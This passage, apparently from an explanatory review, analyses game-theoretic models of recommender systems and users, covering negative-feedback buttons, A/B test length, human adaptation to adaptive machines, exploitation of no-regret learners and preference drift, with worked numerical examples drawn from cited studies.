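Refusing a tempting item is how the user tells the algorithm what she wants, but it also means losing something she would have enjoyed. Shirali therefore adds a button that takes a little effort to use and that the algorithm can observe, such as an extra click to show disinterest. A user who looks far enough ahead then presses the button on the tempting item and engages with it just under 40% of the time, instead of never.

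With a click that reduces her payoff by 0.4, she now gets about 0.4 × 8 − 0.4 = 2.8 from the first item instead of nothing. She gives up 5.2 rather than 8 and needs 2.6 further items to recover it, so the critical horizon falls from 5 items to 3.6.

| Reward of the tempting item (rewarding item = 10) | Critical horizon without the button | With a click that costs 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1.7 |
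| 8 | 5 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 10 | 6.8 |
| 9.5 | 20 | 13.2 |

She still has to refuse the tempting item most of the time because the button reveals her type to the algorithm without changing its goal. If the algorithm could predict that she would engage with the item more than 40% of the time, it would keep showing it to her.

For the same reason, the button cannot shorten the horizon by more than the ratio of the two engagement lengths, which is 40% here. If the tempting item held users for 40 steps instead of 10, the limit would be 10%, so in the model the button helps least against the content that holds users longest.

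The cost of clicking doesn't help the user. The critical horizon is shortest when that cost is close to zero, and once it reaches 3.2, she does better to ignore the button. In many signalling games, a signal is believed because it is too costly for others to imitate. Here, users who prefer the tempting item don't want to imitate her, so a platform that wanted to help would make the button as easy to use as possible.

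### Buttons on real platforms

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) compared skipping with TikTok's "Not Interested" button in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*. They ran automated accounts in the phone app, trained one to show an interest in a topic, and copied its viewing history to new accounts. The new accounts differed only in what they did next.

In a first test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the next 200 items for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped everything, and 4.75% for accounts that watched each cooking video and then marked it "Not Interested". The last share was statistically indistinguishable from that of an account with no history. In fifteen further runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting, the "Not Interested" button worked better than skipping in ten and about equally well in five.

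The ranking fits the model, but the details don't. Shirali's algorithm needs only one refusal, whereas on TikTok a whole phase of skipping only halved the share of cooking videos. The accounts that used the button still watched every cooking video they got, so an algorithm that maximised only watch time would have kept showing them more. TikTok apparently treats the button partly as a request, or as a warning that the user is unhappy, and in that case the 40% limit need not apply.

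The button is also harder to find than the model's extra click. On TikTok, users open the share menu or press and hold the video to reach it. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, tested YouTube's version in 2022. The button removed 88% of unwanted recommendations from the home page on average, but 44% of the 300 American adults surveyed didn't know it existed. Users who don't know about the button face the longer horizon. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) examines data on 27,000 users of the Chinese video app Kuaishou, about 29% of whom gave negative feedback on at least one video during data collection.

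### Does the algorithm know users' strategies?

Shirali defends this assumption by pointing to the amount of behavioural data that platforms hold, which is reasonable for common types. But the algorithm has data on how a type behaves, and the model lets the whole type change its strategy as if it were one person. A single user can't do that. If everyone else of her type always engages with the tempting item, the algorithm has no data on anyone else refusing it, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine what to infer from her refusal. She can steer the algorithm only if others like her also refuse.

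It is also uncertain whether users lead. Zrnic and colleagues found that, for classifiers, the side that updates much more slowly leads. If the same holds for recommenders, the platform can choose who leads by choosing how often to update. Recommenders that retrain constantly fit Shirali's order of moves, in which users commit first, but only as long as the platform chooses to keep retraining that often.

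### Can users commit?

Beyond the critical horizon, refusing is in the user's interest when the time comes to do it, so in principle she needs no outside help to keep to her plan. But the margin can be small. At δ = 0.9, with rewards of 8 and 10, refusing now is worth 90 to her, while engaging once more and refusing next time is worth 89. If she gives the item on the screen more than 12.5% extra weight, she will put off refusing. She will reason the same way when the next item arrives, and may never refuse even though she always intends to.

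In the model, System 2 discounts the future at a constant rate, which rules out this kind of procrastination. But some people in Allcott and colleagues' experiment paid to keep a time limit on their apps, so they evidently didn't trust themselves to stop without one.

Kaplan and colleagues also measured what happens when commitment fails. After 200 videos of skipping, some accounts began to watch the topic again. Compared with accounts that kept skipping, they got significantly more of it in all five runs on cooking, four of five on fitness and two of five on sports betting. Such relapses were less common after the button than after skipping. A feed that responds this quickly to renewed interest is useful to someone who has changed her mind, but someone trying to break a habit has to keep refusing the topic.

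### Do interests stay fixed during a session?

A type lasts exactly one session. The woman with the calm music might take a break and then want to hear her favourite singer, but the algorithm would already have ruled out the type of user who wants him for the rest of the session. A real recommender would have to allow for such changes and therefore treat each refusal as weaker evidence.

The opposite difficulty arises at the start of each session, when the algorithm returns to the population's average because people want different things at different times. The user must then forgo another reward by refusing an item. With rewards of 8 and 10, refusing leaves her worse off in any session of fewer than five items, however patient she is. If she has a one-in-four chance of leaving after each item, her effective discount factor is at most 0.75, below the 0.8 she needs to benefit from refusing.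 People who open an app for a few minutes at a time may therefore never find it worthwhile to steer the algorithm, even if they use it many times a day.

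## Modelling both sides as learners: which equilibrium they reach

In each of the models so far, at least one side works out its best strategy in advance, from detailed knowledge of how the other will respond. Real platforms and users mostly adjust as they go. A platform tries a change on some of its users and keeps it if the figures improve, while a user comes back less often after a few disappointing visits. The outcome depends largely on how long each side waits before judging a change.

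### Short tests and long tests

In the visits game, when a share *x* of the feed's items are tempting, each visit lasts 2 + 10*x* minutes, and a user who has adapted to the feed makes 12 − 16*x* visits a week. Suppose the platform doesn't know how visits depend on *x* and looks for the best feed by testing small increases in *x*.

A test that ends before users change how often they visit measures only the change in visit length. At *x* = 0 the user makes 12 visits a week, so raising *x* by 0.01 appears to add 1.2 minutes a week, a rate of 120 minutes per unit of *x*. A longer test would also measure the 0.16 visits a week that the user drops once she has adapted. Losing them removes 0.32 minutes a week, so the lasting gain is 0.88 minutes, or 88 per unit. At *x* = 0.275, the short test still shows a gain of 76 per unit, but the long-run gain is 0.

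Suppose that after each test the platform raises *x* by a thousandth of the measured rate, and users' behaviour then settles before the next test. With short tests, *x* starts at 0 and closes 16% of the remaining distance to 0.75 at each step, so the first step takes it to 0.12. Weekly minutes rise from 24 to about 36 by the third step, then fall to 17 by the tenth and 3 by the twentieth, even though every test showed a gain. The process approaches a Nash equilibrium in which users make no visits. With long tests, *x* reaches 0.269 after ten steps and levels off at 0.275, which maximises long-run engagement.

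Most tests would fall between these extremes. The table assumes that each week a user closes a tenth of the gap between her current number of visits and the number she would eventually settle at with that feed, and that the platform judges a change by the last week of the test.

| Length of test | Share of the user's adjustment it captures | *x* at which tests stop showing a gain | Minutes a week | User surplus |
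|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits held fixed | 0% | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 weeks | 19% | 0.60 | 19.4 | 0.7 |
| 12 weeks | 72% | 0.35 | 35.1 | 5.0 |
| 26 weeks | 94% | 0.29 | 36.1 | 6.7 |
| Until she has fully adapted | 100% | 0.275 | 36.1 | 7.2 |

A platform that ran 12-week tests would lose only about 3% of the minutes it could have had, but its users would lose about 30% of their surplus. A small error in *x* barely changes the platform's total near the peak of a curve, but the user's surplus falls steadily as *x* rises. The platform therefore has much less reason than its users to want longer tests.

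### People playing against an adapting machine

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, put people in the position of the player who tests while the other side reacts. The study began as a preprint, and *Scientific Reports* published a journal version in August 2025. Participants moved a cursor left or right to choose a number *h*, and a computer chose a number *m*, which they couldn't see. A bar on the screen showed their current cost, and their only instruction was to keep it as small as possible. The costs were

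human's cost = *h*²/2 + 7*m*²/30 − *hm*/3 + 2*h*/15 − 22*m*/75 + 12/125

machine's cost = *m*²/2 + *h*² − *hm*

The machine's best response to *h* is *m* = *h*, and the person's best response to *m* is *h* = *m*/3 − 2/15. Both conditions hold only at *h* = *m* = −0.2, which is the Nash equilibrium. A person who leads can rely on the machine to choose *m* = *h*. Replacing *m* with *h* in the person's cost gives 0.4*h*² − 0.16*h* + 0.096, which is lowest at *h* = 0.2, so the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium is *h* = *m* = 0.2.

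The formulas give these costs for the outcomes that matter in the experiments:

| Outcome | *h* | *m* | Human's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Human-led Stackelberg equilibrium | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Consistent conjectures (explained below) | 0.276 | 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

Each of the three experiments had 20 participants, whom the researchers recruited online and paid a flat $2.

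In the first experiment, the machine kept moving *m* in the direction that lowered its own cost, at one of seven speeds. Each person played 14 trials of 40 seconds, two at each speed. At the slowest speed people ended up near the Nash equilibrium, and at the fastest near the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium. At both speeds, their positions differed significantly from the other equilibrium but not from the one they ended up near.

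The slowest speed was zero, with *m* fixed at −0.2, so that condition tested only whether people could find the best reply to a constant. The fast condition is more informative, because people who had not been told the machine's rule still found the position that was best given that *m* would follow them.

The explanation is the same as for short and long tests. Someone who moves the cursor slightly and watches the bar is running a small test. If the machine is slow, the bar shows the effect of the move with *m* unchanged, and the person moves toward the Nash equilibrium. If the machine is fast, the bar already includes the machine's reaction to the move.

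Speed alone wouldn't have this effect if each side followed the immediate slope of its own objective. Chasnov and colleagues point out that the points where such a process can settle are the same at any speed. In the visits game, too, if the platform always raises *x* when that lengthens current visits, and the user always moves towards the best number of visits for the current feed, play ends with no visits whichever side is faster. The outcome changes only when one side's measurements include the other's reaction.

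A later experiment at the same university supports this account. Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, tested 30 people on each version of a similar game, in which one or both players controlled two numbers, and found the same effect of speed. In one version they replaced the single cost with a grid of 49 shaded dots, which showed what the cost would be at nearby positions if the machine stayed where it was. This moved outcomes towards the Nash equilibrium, which is worse for the human. People seem to have relied on the grid, which gave them the results of 49 short tests at once.

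The comparison has a weakness, because different people used the two displays and the software recorded 24 samples a second with the grid and 60 with the other display. If the machine updated once per sample, it updated more slowly with the grid, which would push outcomes in the same direction.

### Machines that adjust their rule

In the other two experiments by Chasnov and colleagues, the machine followed a rule that set *m* as a multiple of *h*, sometimes plus a constant, and changed the rule between 20-second trials.

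In the second experiment, the machine tried to model the person by shifting its rule slightly between trials and estimating how the person's position responded. It then adopted the rule that would be best if that response stayed the same. After ten rounds, the machine's rules had moved significantly towards the point of consistent conjectures, where each side's belief about how the other responds is correct. The positions hadn't moved significantly. The shift in rules favoured the person at the machine's expense. The machine had treated the person's way of responding as fixed, but the person changed it whenever the rule changed.

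In the third experiment, the machine did not model the person. It ran pairs of trials with slightly different multiples *L* in the rule *m* = *L* × *h*, compared its own costs, and moved *L* in the direction that lowered them. This moved play from the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium to the machine's own optimum, where *m* and *h* are both 0.

Near *h* = 0, moving the cursor to the right adds 2/15 per unit to the person's cost, but each unit that *m* follows subtracts 22/75. When *L* = 5/11, the two effects cancel, so the person has no reason to leave 0. The machine's final multiples differed significantly from 5/11, but its costs didn't differ significantly from the lowest possible.

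The machine did better than the fast machine in the first experiment, but the person did worse. The person's cost is 0.096 at the machine's optimum, which is higher than the 0.080 at the Stackelberg equilibrium but still lower than the 0.144 at the Nash equilibrium. Each trial was long enough for the person to settle into a new position before the machine measured the result. The machine needed no information about what the person wanted, only a measure of its own performance once the person had adapted.

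### What a cursor task can show about feeds

The experiments show that people can reach a predicted equilibrium without knowing the rules of the game or seeing the other player's moves, and that a machine can steer people who are doing the best they can for themselves. Both findings make it more plausible that users and recommenders reach equilibria that neither has calculated.

The task was much easier than using a feed, however. The bar showed participants exactly how well they were doing, many times a second. A feed user has no such measure of how good her evening was, and the effect of skipping a video may appear days later, among many other changes. The researchers also assigned the costs, so the results are not evidence about what users want, or about users whose impulses and considered wishes differ.

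People don't benefit from a fast machine in every game. In the cursor task, they gained because they could use the machine's response, *m* = *h*. In the visits game, where the platform responds only to the number of visits, the user gained nothing by leading. A feed that responds within minutes to what a user skips may be more like the cursor task, but this depends on which of her actions the platform responds to.

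### Learners without regret

Theorists often describe learners by how well they do, without specifying their method. Suppose a user watches comedies on some evenings and news on others, and gets 60 units of enjoyment over 100 evenings. If she had watched comedies every evening, she would have got 80. Her regret is the difference, 20 units in total or 0.2 per evening. A no-regret learner is one whose regret per round shrinks towards zero over time, whatever the other player does.

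Choosing whatever has the best record so far can fail badly. If comedies and news are good on alternate evenings, a user who does this may choose the wrong one every time. The review *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) shows that an opponent can defeat any non-random rule by predicting its next choice. A standard solution is to choose at random, but raise the odds of each action by a fixed factor for every unit of payoff it would have earned.

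With payoffs between 0 and 1, *k* possible actions and *n* rounds, this method can guarantee a regret of at most 2√(ln *k*/*n*) per round. For 10 kinds of video and 1,000 rounds, this bound is about 0.10.

The guarantee assumes that the learner finds out after each round what every action would have earned. A platform sees only the reaction to the video it showed, so it has to show each kind of video at random occasionally. The best guarantee in Hartline's review for this case is weaker, at about 0.40 after 1,000 rounds, and returns to 0.04 only after 100,000. Random exploration does prevent the trap in the earlier cooking example, where the platform never tried news.

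When both players are no-regret learners, their play need not settle down and may cycle forever. In the long run, though, their full record of play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player could have done better by replacing all of their choices with one fixed action. A Nash equilibrium also requires the players' choices to be statistically independent. Simple learners can't be relied on to find a Nash equilibrium, since for some games even the best known algorithms take impractically long to compute one.

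In the visits game, the platform's regret compares the minutes it got with what it would have got from another feed if the user had made the same visits. With the visits held fixed, *x* = 1 would have brought more minutes than any lower *x*, so the platform has no regret only if it showed *x* = 1 at every visit. The user would then have done better to stay away, so both can be without regret only if the user never visits, as in the Nash equilibria. A platform that learns well by this measure still makes the fixed-behaviour assumption, because it calculates what it missed as though the user would never have reacted.

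### Why some learners can be exploited

A platform facing a no-regret user does better if it is not a no-regret learner itself. If it keeps *x* at 0.275 every week, the user will learn to make about 7.6 visits, and the platform will get 36.1 minutes, the Stackelberg leader's payoff. Deng, Schneider and Sivan prove in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) that, under mild assumptions, a player can always secure at least the Stackelberg payoff against a no-regret learner. They also ask whether the player can get more.

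The answer is no if the learner has only two actions, but yes if it has three or more and is "mean-based". Mean-based learners, such as the random method described above, rarely choose an action whose average payoff over the whole history is clearly below the best. Hartline explains the proof with a game like the following, in which the leader chooses a row and the learner a column. Each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the learner's.

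| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader wants to play Down while the learner plays Right, but a learner who expects Down will choose Middle. If the leader commits to playing Up with a fixed probability, it can get at most 0.

Suppose instead that the leader plays Up for 1,000 rounds and then Down for 1,000, and that the learner always chooses the column with the highest total so far. After 1,000 rounds of Up, Left would have earned 100 in total, Middle −1,000 and Right 0, so the learner has been playing Left. Once the leader switches to Down, Left's total falls to 0 within 100 rounds, and the learner moves to Right. Middle is now the best reply, but its total is −900 and doesn't reach 0 until the end of the game, so the learner stays with Right. The leader earns 2 in each of those 900 rounds, an average of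 0.9 per round over the whole game.

The learner ends with no regret, because it has earned 0 in total and no single column would have earned more. But in the 900 rounds in which it played Right, it would have earned 900 by playing Middle. Comparisons like this give the learner's swap regret, which is how much more it could have earned by replacing each action with the best alternative for the rounds in which it played that action.

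A learner without swap regret compares each action it plays with the alternatives separately, using only the rounds in which it played that action. When it first plays Right, Middle's deficit from earlier rounds doesn't count, so the learner immediately finds that Middle is better and switches. Deng and colleagues prove that no strategy earns more than the Stackelberg payoff against such a learner in the long run. If both players learn this way, the record of play is a correlated equilibrium, in which neither player could gain by replacing every use of one action with another.

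The platform can do the same to the user in the visits game if she decides how often to visit from the average feed she has seen so far. Suppose it sets *x* = 0 for 50 weeks and *x* = 1 for the next 50. She makes 12 visits a week in the first half. In the second half her visits fall only gradually, to about 4 a week, although each is now worth −1 to her. The platform averages 55 minutes a week over the 100 weeks instead of 36.1. Her surplus averages 1.9 a week, and the best fixed number of visits in hindsight, 4 a week, would have given her 2, so her ordinary regret is only about 0.1 a week. Her swap regret is about 7 a week, because whenever she made 8 visits, for example, the feed was worthless and she should have stayed away.

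A shorter memory wouldn't protect her. If she goes only by last week's feed, the platform can alternate between *x* = 0 and *x* = 0.5. She then visits 12 times in the tempting weeks and 4 times in the clean ones. The platform averages 46 minutes and her surplus is 2, compared with 7.2 when the platform keeps to *x* = 0.275. She can protect herself by recognising the pattern, but averaging over any fixed period doesn't do that.

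Whether people learn in these ways is an empirical question. Hartline cites work by Nisan and Noti in which a method that assumes low regret made better predictions than classical models for several experiments with human subjects. But learners with low regret can still be exploited. Having no swap regret protects them only in games where neither side has private information, and in other games they need still stronger guarantees.

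Exploiting a learner also requires knowing how it will respond. Handina, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners*, cite a proof that against some no-regret learners, finding a strategy close to the Stackelberg leader's can take exponentially many rounds in the number of actions the leader has. They show that in a large class of games, an accurate simulator of the learner makes the search manageable. A platform might build such a simulator from other users' records, but a single user has nothing comparable.

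Handina and colleagues prove, however, that a player with a prediction of unknown quality can't in general guarantee both a near-Stackelberg payoff when the prediction is good and low regret when it is bad.

### When the user is still learning her own tastes

In the models so far, the user knows what each item is worth to her, at least once she has looked at it. *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies a user who has to learn this from experience. In each round the system offers two items. She picks one using her current estimate of her own tastes, experiences it, and revises the estimate. The system observes only which item she picked. Its objective is to recommend what is best for her, so any failure comes from a lack of information rather than a conflict of interest.

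Suppose comedies are worth 3 to a user and documentaries 5, but she has seen few documentaries and expects them to be worth 2. Offered one of each, she picks the comedy. The system then ranks comedies higher for her and stops offering documentaries, so she never discovers her mistake. Her choices would be consistent for years and would not reveal the error to the system. Treating such errors as random noise doesn't help, because noise averages out over time, while this error persists as long as she avoids documentaries.

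In the model, the user's estimate for an item becomes more accurate only as she consumes similar items. A number γ, from 0 up to 1/2, measures how unreliable she remains. It is higher if she learns more slowly or if her choices depart further from her estimates. Yao and colleagues design an algorithm that tracks a region of tastes she might have and uses her choices to rule out parts of it. Because she may be wrong, the algorithm has to determine when a choice is reliable enough to use.

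The system's regret is how much less the user gets from the items it offers than from the best item available. Its total regret over *T* rounds provably grows roughly in proportion to *T* raised to the power 1/2 + γ.

To cut average regret to a tenth, a system needs about 100 times as many rounds if γ is close to 0, 10,000 times as many if γ is 0.25, and 10 billion times as many if γ is 0.4. If γ is 1/2, the user's estimates may never approach her true tastes, and the system can't learn them either. Regret also grows with the square of the number of dimensions needed to describe her tastes.

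Yao and colleagues tested the algorithm only on synthetic data. Their set-up also makes the system's task easier, because the user always takes one of the two items offered. If the system offered her two documentaries, she would take one and learn something about documentaries, whereas a real user might close the app.

### When users follow recommendations blindly

A system can also fail to learn from users who already know what they want. *Deviation-Based Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2021) uses the example of a navigation app. The app has data on current traffic, while local drivers know the roads, including hazards that aren't on the map. The app records only whether a driver took the recommended route, not how the trip went. It can learn about the roads when drivers ignore its advice, but drivers who trust the advice have little reason to ignore it.

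Suppose a back road is 3 minutes faster than the main road in normal traffic. Local drivers know this, but the app's estimate is 5 minutes. Traffic changes the difference by an amount that only the app can measure, which averages zero and has a standard deviation of 10 minutes. The app recommends the back road unless traffic has slowed it by more than 5 minutes relative to the main road.

A driver who gets this recommendation can work out that traffic gives the back road an average advantage of about 5 minutes, so she expects to save 8 minutes and follows the advice. If the app recommends the main road, traffic has made the back road about 11 minutes worse on average, so she follows that advice too.

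On about 7% of trips, traffic makes the back road between 3 and 5 minutes worse, and the advice is wrong. The driver can't tell which trips these are. The app can't learn anything either, because she would follow either recommendation whether the back road's normal advantage was −5 minutes, 11 minutes or anything in between. Komiyama and Noda prove that the number of drivers needed for the next improvement grows exponentially as the app's knowledge gets better, so the small loss per trip continues for a very long time.

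Their remedy is a third message, that the app is "on the fence". If the app sends it when it estimates that the two routes are within a minute of each other, the driver can infer that traffic has made the back road about 5 minutes worse. She knows that the back road's normal advantage is only 3 minutes, so she takes the main road, and the app learns that its 5-minute estimate of that advantage was too high.

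With this message, the total loss stays below a fixed limit no matter how many drivers there are. In one simulation, it reduced the loss by 99% compared with always recommending a route. Systems that experiment on their users often make some of them worse off to benefit later ones, but here no driver has to accept a worse trip for that purpose.

Each driver in the model makes a single trip, so none has a reason to mislead the app to get better advice later. Drivers are also experts, and the app would learn little from the third message if they had no knowledge of their own to act on. Autoplay video feeds come close to the case in which learning stalls, because a user who lets the next video play may be enjoying it or may simply have accepted the default.

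## Modelling preferences that change with the recommendations

In the models so far, users could hide their tastes, misjudge them or act against them, but their tastes stayed the same. In models of preference drift, what a user watches changes what she later likes. Such a model needs a description of her tastes, a rule for how each recommendation changes them, and an algorithm that retrains on her changed behaviour and recommends again. The choice of rule matters because plausible rules lead to different long-run outcomes.

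### A rule for how tastes move

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, describe a user's tastes by a preference vector, a list with one number for each feature an item can have. Each item has a vector of the same kind. Multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results gives the user's affinity for the item. All vectors have length 1, so affinity runs from −1 (strong dislike) to 1 (a perfect match). After each item, her preferences become

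old preferences + *η* × affinity × item

rescaled to length 1. The step size *η* measures how impressionable she is. If she likes the item, her preferences move towards it, and if she dislikes it, they move away. Psychologists call this tendency biased assimilation.

Suppose the two features are true crime and nature, and a user has preferences (0.6, 0.8), so she likes both but prefers nature. The platform shows her only crime videos with the vector (1, 0), and *η* is 0.5. Her affinity for the first video is 0.6, so her preferences become (0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6, 0.8) = (0.9, 0.8), which rescales to (0.75, 0.66). A second user, who dislikes crime, starts at (−0.6, 0.8) and gets the same videos.

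| Videos watched | User who likes crime | User who dislikes crime |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.60, 0.80) | (−0.60, 0.80) |
| 1 | (0.75, 0.66) | (−0.75, 0.66) |
| 2 | (0.86, 0.51) | (−0.86, 0.51) |
| 3 | (0.93, 0.37) | (−0.93, 0.37) |
| 5 | (0.98, 0.17) | (−0.98, 0.17) |
| 10 | (1.00, 0.02) | (−1.00, 0.02) |

Each video divides the ratio of the second number to the first by 1 + *η*. With a smaller step size, the same change takes more videos, about 41 times as many for *η* = 0.01. Only a user with an affinity of exactly zero would keep her original preferences.

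Both users lose their interest in nature without seeing any nature videos, because the rescaling lets one taste grow only if the others shrink. This is an assumption rather than a finding, though it may be reasonable for someone with a fixed amount of free time.

### Why the platform can succeed without learning much

If the platform's payoff is the user's affinity for each video, it can get at most 1 per video. With crime videos it gets 0.6, then 0.75, then 0.86, and its total shortfall from the maximum never exceeds about 0.92. With nature videos, which suit her better, the total shortfall is about 0.40. The platform therefore loses about half of one video's maximum payoff in total by showing her crime instead of nature, however long she stays.

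The platform only needs to know whether a user's affinity for an item is positive. Dean and Morgenstern give a simple procedure that uses two opposed items. The platform shows one of them repeatedly, adds up the user's reactions, and switches to the other if the total is negative. It then keeps showing the chosen item permanently. They conclude that policies can do well under these dynamics by learning very little about users and changing their preferences to suit the content.

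The strength of this conclusion depends on how quickly tastes change. With *η* = 0.01, choosing the wrong genre loses about 17 videos' worth of affinity instead of half a video's worth. This is still a one-time loss spread over the early period, but an impatient platform, or one whose users often leave early, would have good reason to avoid it.

In this model, the platform changes users' preferences without intending to. If it shows each user the catalogue item closest to their tastes, that user's preferences converge on the item. Users who began with different tastes but had the same closest item end up with the same preferences, which Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse.

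### Keeping tastes where they are

A platform that wants to leave the first user's preferences at (0.6, 0.8) can show her a video with exactly that mixture. If it has no such video, any single video will pull her preferences towards itself, but a random selection of videos can keep them where they are.

Suppose the catalogue has two suitable kinds of video, crime with some nature (0.92, 0.39) and almost pure nature (0.12, 0.99). They lie 30 degrees either side of her preferences, and the platform shows each half of the time. A video's pull on her preferences is proportional to her affinity for it times the sine of the angle between them, a product that is greatest at 45 degrees. If chance moves her preferences 5 degrees towards the crime video, that video's pull falls to 0.38 and the nature video's rises to 0.47, so on average her preferences move back.

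With videos 60 degrees to either side, the nearer one would influence her more and she would drift away from her original tastes. The method therefore requires a catalogue with enough items fairly close to those tastes. Dean and Morgenstern give the general conditions and show how to compute the best mixture.

The mixture also lowers the platform's payoff, because her affinity for both videos stays at about 0.87. If the platform showed only one of them, her affinity for that video would rise towards 1. By keeping her tastes unchanged, the platform gives up about 13% of its possible payoff on every video for as long as she uses the service.

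Two further requirements are hard to meet in practice. The guarantee assumes that users become less impressionable over time, because with a fixed step size each video still turns her preferences, by about 9 degrees when *η* is 0.5. The platform must also know her original preferences, but it can learn them only by showing her videos, which change her preferences. Dean and Morgenstern prove that the platform can in principle recover the original preferences from her reactions if the videos cover all the features and the reactions contain no noise. They leave a method for noisy reactions to later work.

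### Opinions that headlines can move

*The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2018) uses a different rule. The user has an opinion between −1 and 1 on one issue, and a news service sends her articles that are either for (+1) or against (−1). After each headline, her opinion becomes a weighted average of her initial opinion, her current opinion and the article's position. In the paper's example, the weights are 0.15, 0.70 and 0.15.

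Every headline pulls the user towards its own side, even if she disagrees with it and doesn't click on it. Her bias affects only her clicks. She clicks on an article with probability ½ + ½ × opinion × position, so at an opinion of 0.3 she clicks on 65% of the articles in favour and 35% of those against.

The service compares the click rates of the two sides so far. It sends the more successful side 95% of the time and the other side 5% of the time. If articles in favour are ahead, the average position she sees is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. Starting from 0.3, her opinion settles on average at (0.15 × 0.3 + 0.15 × 0.9)/0.3 = 0.6. If articles against are ahead, it settles at −0.3. The formulas give these results for different amounts of randomness:

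| Share of articles from the less successful side | Opinion if articles in favour lead | Clicks per 100 articles | Opinion if articles against lead | Clicks per 100 articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.60 | 77 | −0.30 | 63.5 |
| 25% | 0.40 | 60 | −0.10 | 52.5 |
| 50% | 0.15 | 50 | 0.15 | 50 |

A user who starts mildly in favour can end up mildly against. The service first sends her one article from each side, and in about 13% of cases she clicks only on the one against. The service then sends her more articles against, her opinion shifts the same way, and her later clicks seem to confirm that it chose correctly.

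Random exploration would have solved the problem for the platform that showed only cooking videos. Here the service does explore, but it can still keep recommending the side that brings fewer clicks, because the user has come to dislike the other side by the time the service samples it.

Rossi and colleagues find that making recommendations more random reduces both their effect on users' opinions and the click rate. An operator that wants clicks therefore has a reason to tolerate more extreme opinions, even if it has no view on the issue.

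### Scores that keep growing

In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2021), Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues study matrix factorisation, a common design that scores each item by how well its vector matches the user's estimated vector. The system uses the score to predict the probability that she will like the item. They assume that the user always likes items with positive scores somewhat more than predicted, and items with negative scores somewhat less. The gap between her actual and predicted liking is largest at moderate scores and fades once she has a firm opinion.

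For an item with a score of 0.5, the system predicts a 62% chance of a like. If the user's sensitivity is 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, the actual chance is 79%. If the engineers retrain the system until it predicts 79%, the actual chance rises to 85%, and after another round it rises to 86%. The prediction is always slightly lower than the actual chance.

Kalimeris and colleagues prove that the only fixed point of the process is a user vector of zeros, where the system predicts a 50% chance that the user likes any item. This point is unstable, because from any other starting point the vector gets longer at every step. In their simulations, items separated into those the user almost certainly liked and those she almost certainly didn't. Recommendations narrowed faster when the system concentrated on the highest-scoring items.

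The absence of a stable fixed point follows quite directly from the assumption that users always exceed the system's predictions. That assumption is also odd, because it ties a user's taste for an item to the system's score, whether or not she has seen anything like it. The paper does not establish how far the result extends to other rules.

They also reported an experiment, now more than five years old, on Facebook's video recommendations. Facebook cut the scores of videos with borderline nudity to a tenth of their usual value for users whose recommendations had averaged over 25% such videos for a week. The treated and control groups each had about 37,000 users. Over three weeks, treated users saw progressively less of this content, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. The researchers measured exposure and interactions but not tastes, so the result doesn't show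 that users' tastes had drifted, as they may have disliked the excess from the start.

### Menus for a user with a memory

In Agarwal and Brown's *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*, the platform offers a menu of several items and the user picks one. Her chance of picking each item depends on her memory, which is the share of all her past choices that went to each item. Items she sees but doesn't pick don't affect her memory.

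Suppose, as an illustration, that there are three genres, the menu has room for two, and a genre's appeal is 0.2 plus 0.8 times its share of a viewer's memory. If she has watched all three equally, she picks comedy half the time when it is on the menu. If she has watched only crime and nature, in equal amounts, comedy has an appeal of 0.2 and the others 0.6, so she picks comedy a quarter of the time. If a platform has recommended crime and nature to her for years and then finds that advertisers prefer comedy, it can't quickly restore her interest in comedy.

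Agarwal and Brown let the value of each item to the platform change arbitrarily over time. They prove that no algorithm can always do nearly as well as the best fixed way of choosing menus, even if the platform knows exactly how the user's tastes respond to recommendations. Some menus yield high value later only if the platform commits to them early, and by the time it learns which ones, the user's memory may have made it impossible to switch to them.

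The platform can induce some mixtures of choices whatever the user's memory contains, and it can do nearly as well as the best of these. Its total shortfall grows roughly as the number of rounds to the power ¾, so cutting the average shortfall to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. The proof requires that every item keep some minimum appeal and that the user's responses be predictable from how she behaves when her memory is nearly balanced.

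When the minimum appeal is high enough, these mixtures include all sufficiently varied ones, at least approximately. Agarwal and Brown think this gives platforms a self-interested reason to vary their recommendations, since variety keeps users out of states from which it is hard to bring them back.

### Which results depend on the rule

| Model | What changes the user's tastes | Effect of an item she dislikes | Result of showing one kind of item |
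|---|---|---|---|
| Dean and Morgenstern | Items shown | Pushes her away from it | She converges on it, or on its opposite |
| Rossi and colleagues | Headlines shown | Pulls her towards it | She settles between it and her first opinion |
| Kalimeris and colleagues | The system's scores | She likes it less than predicted | Scores grow without settling |
| Agarwal and Brown | Items chosen | None unless she chooses it | Depends on how memory affects appeal |

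The rules differ most clearly on articles that oppose a user's opinion. Such articles moderate the opinion in Rossi and colleagues' model but harden it in Dean and Morgenstern's. A designer who wanted to reduce polarisation would therefore show more of them under the first model and fewer under the second.

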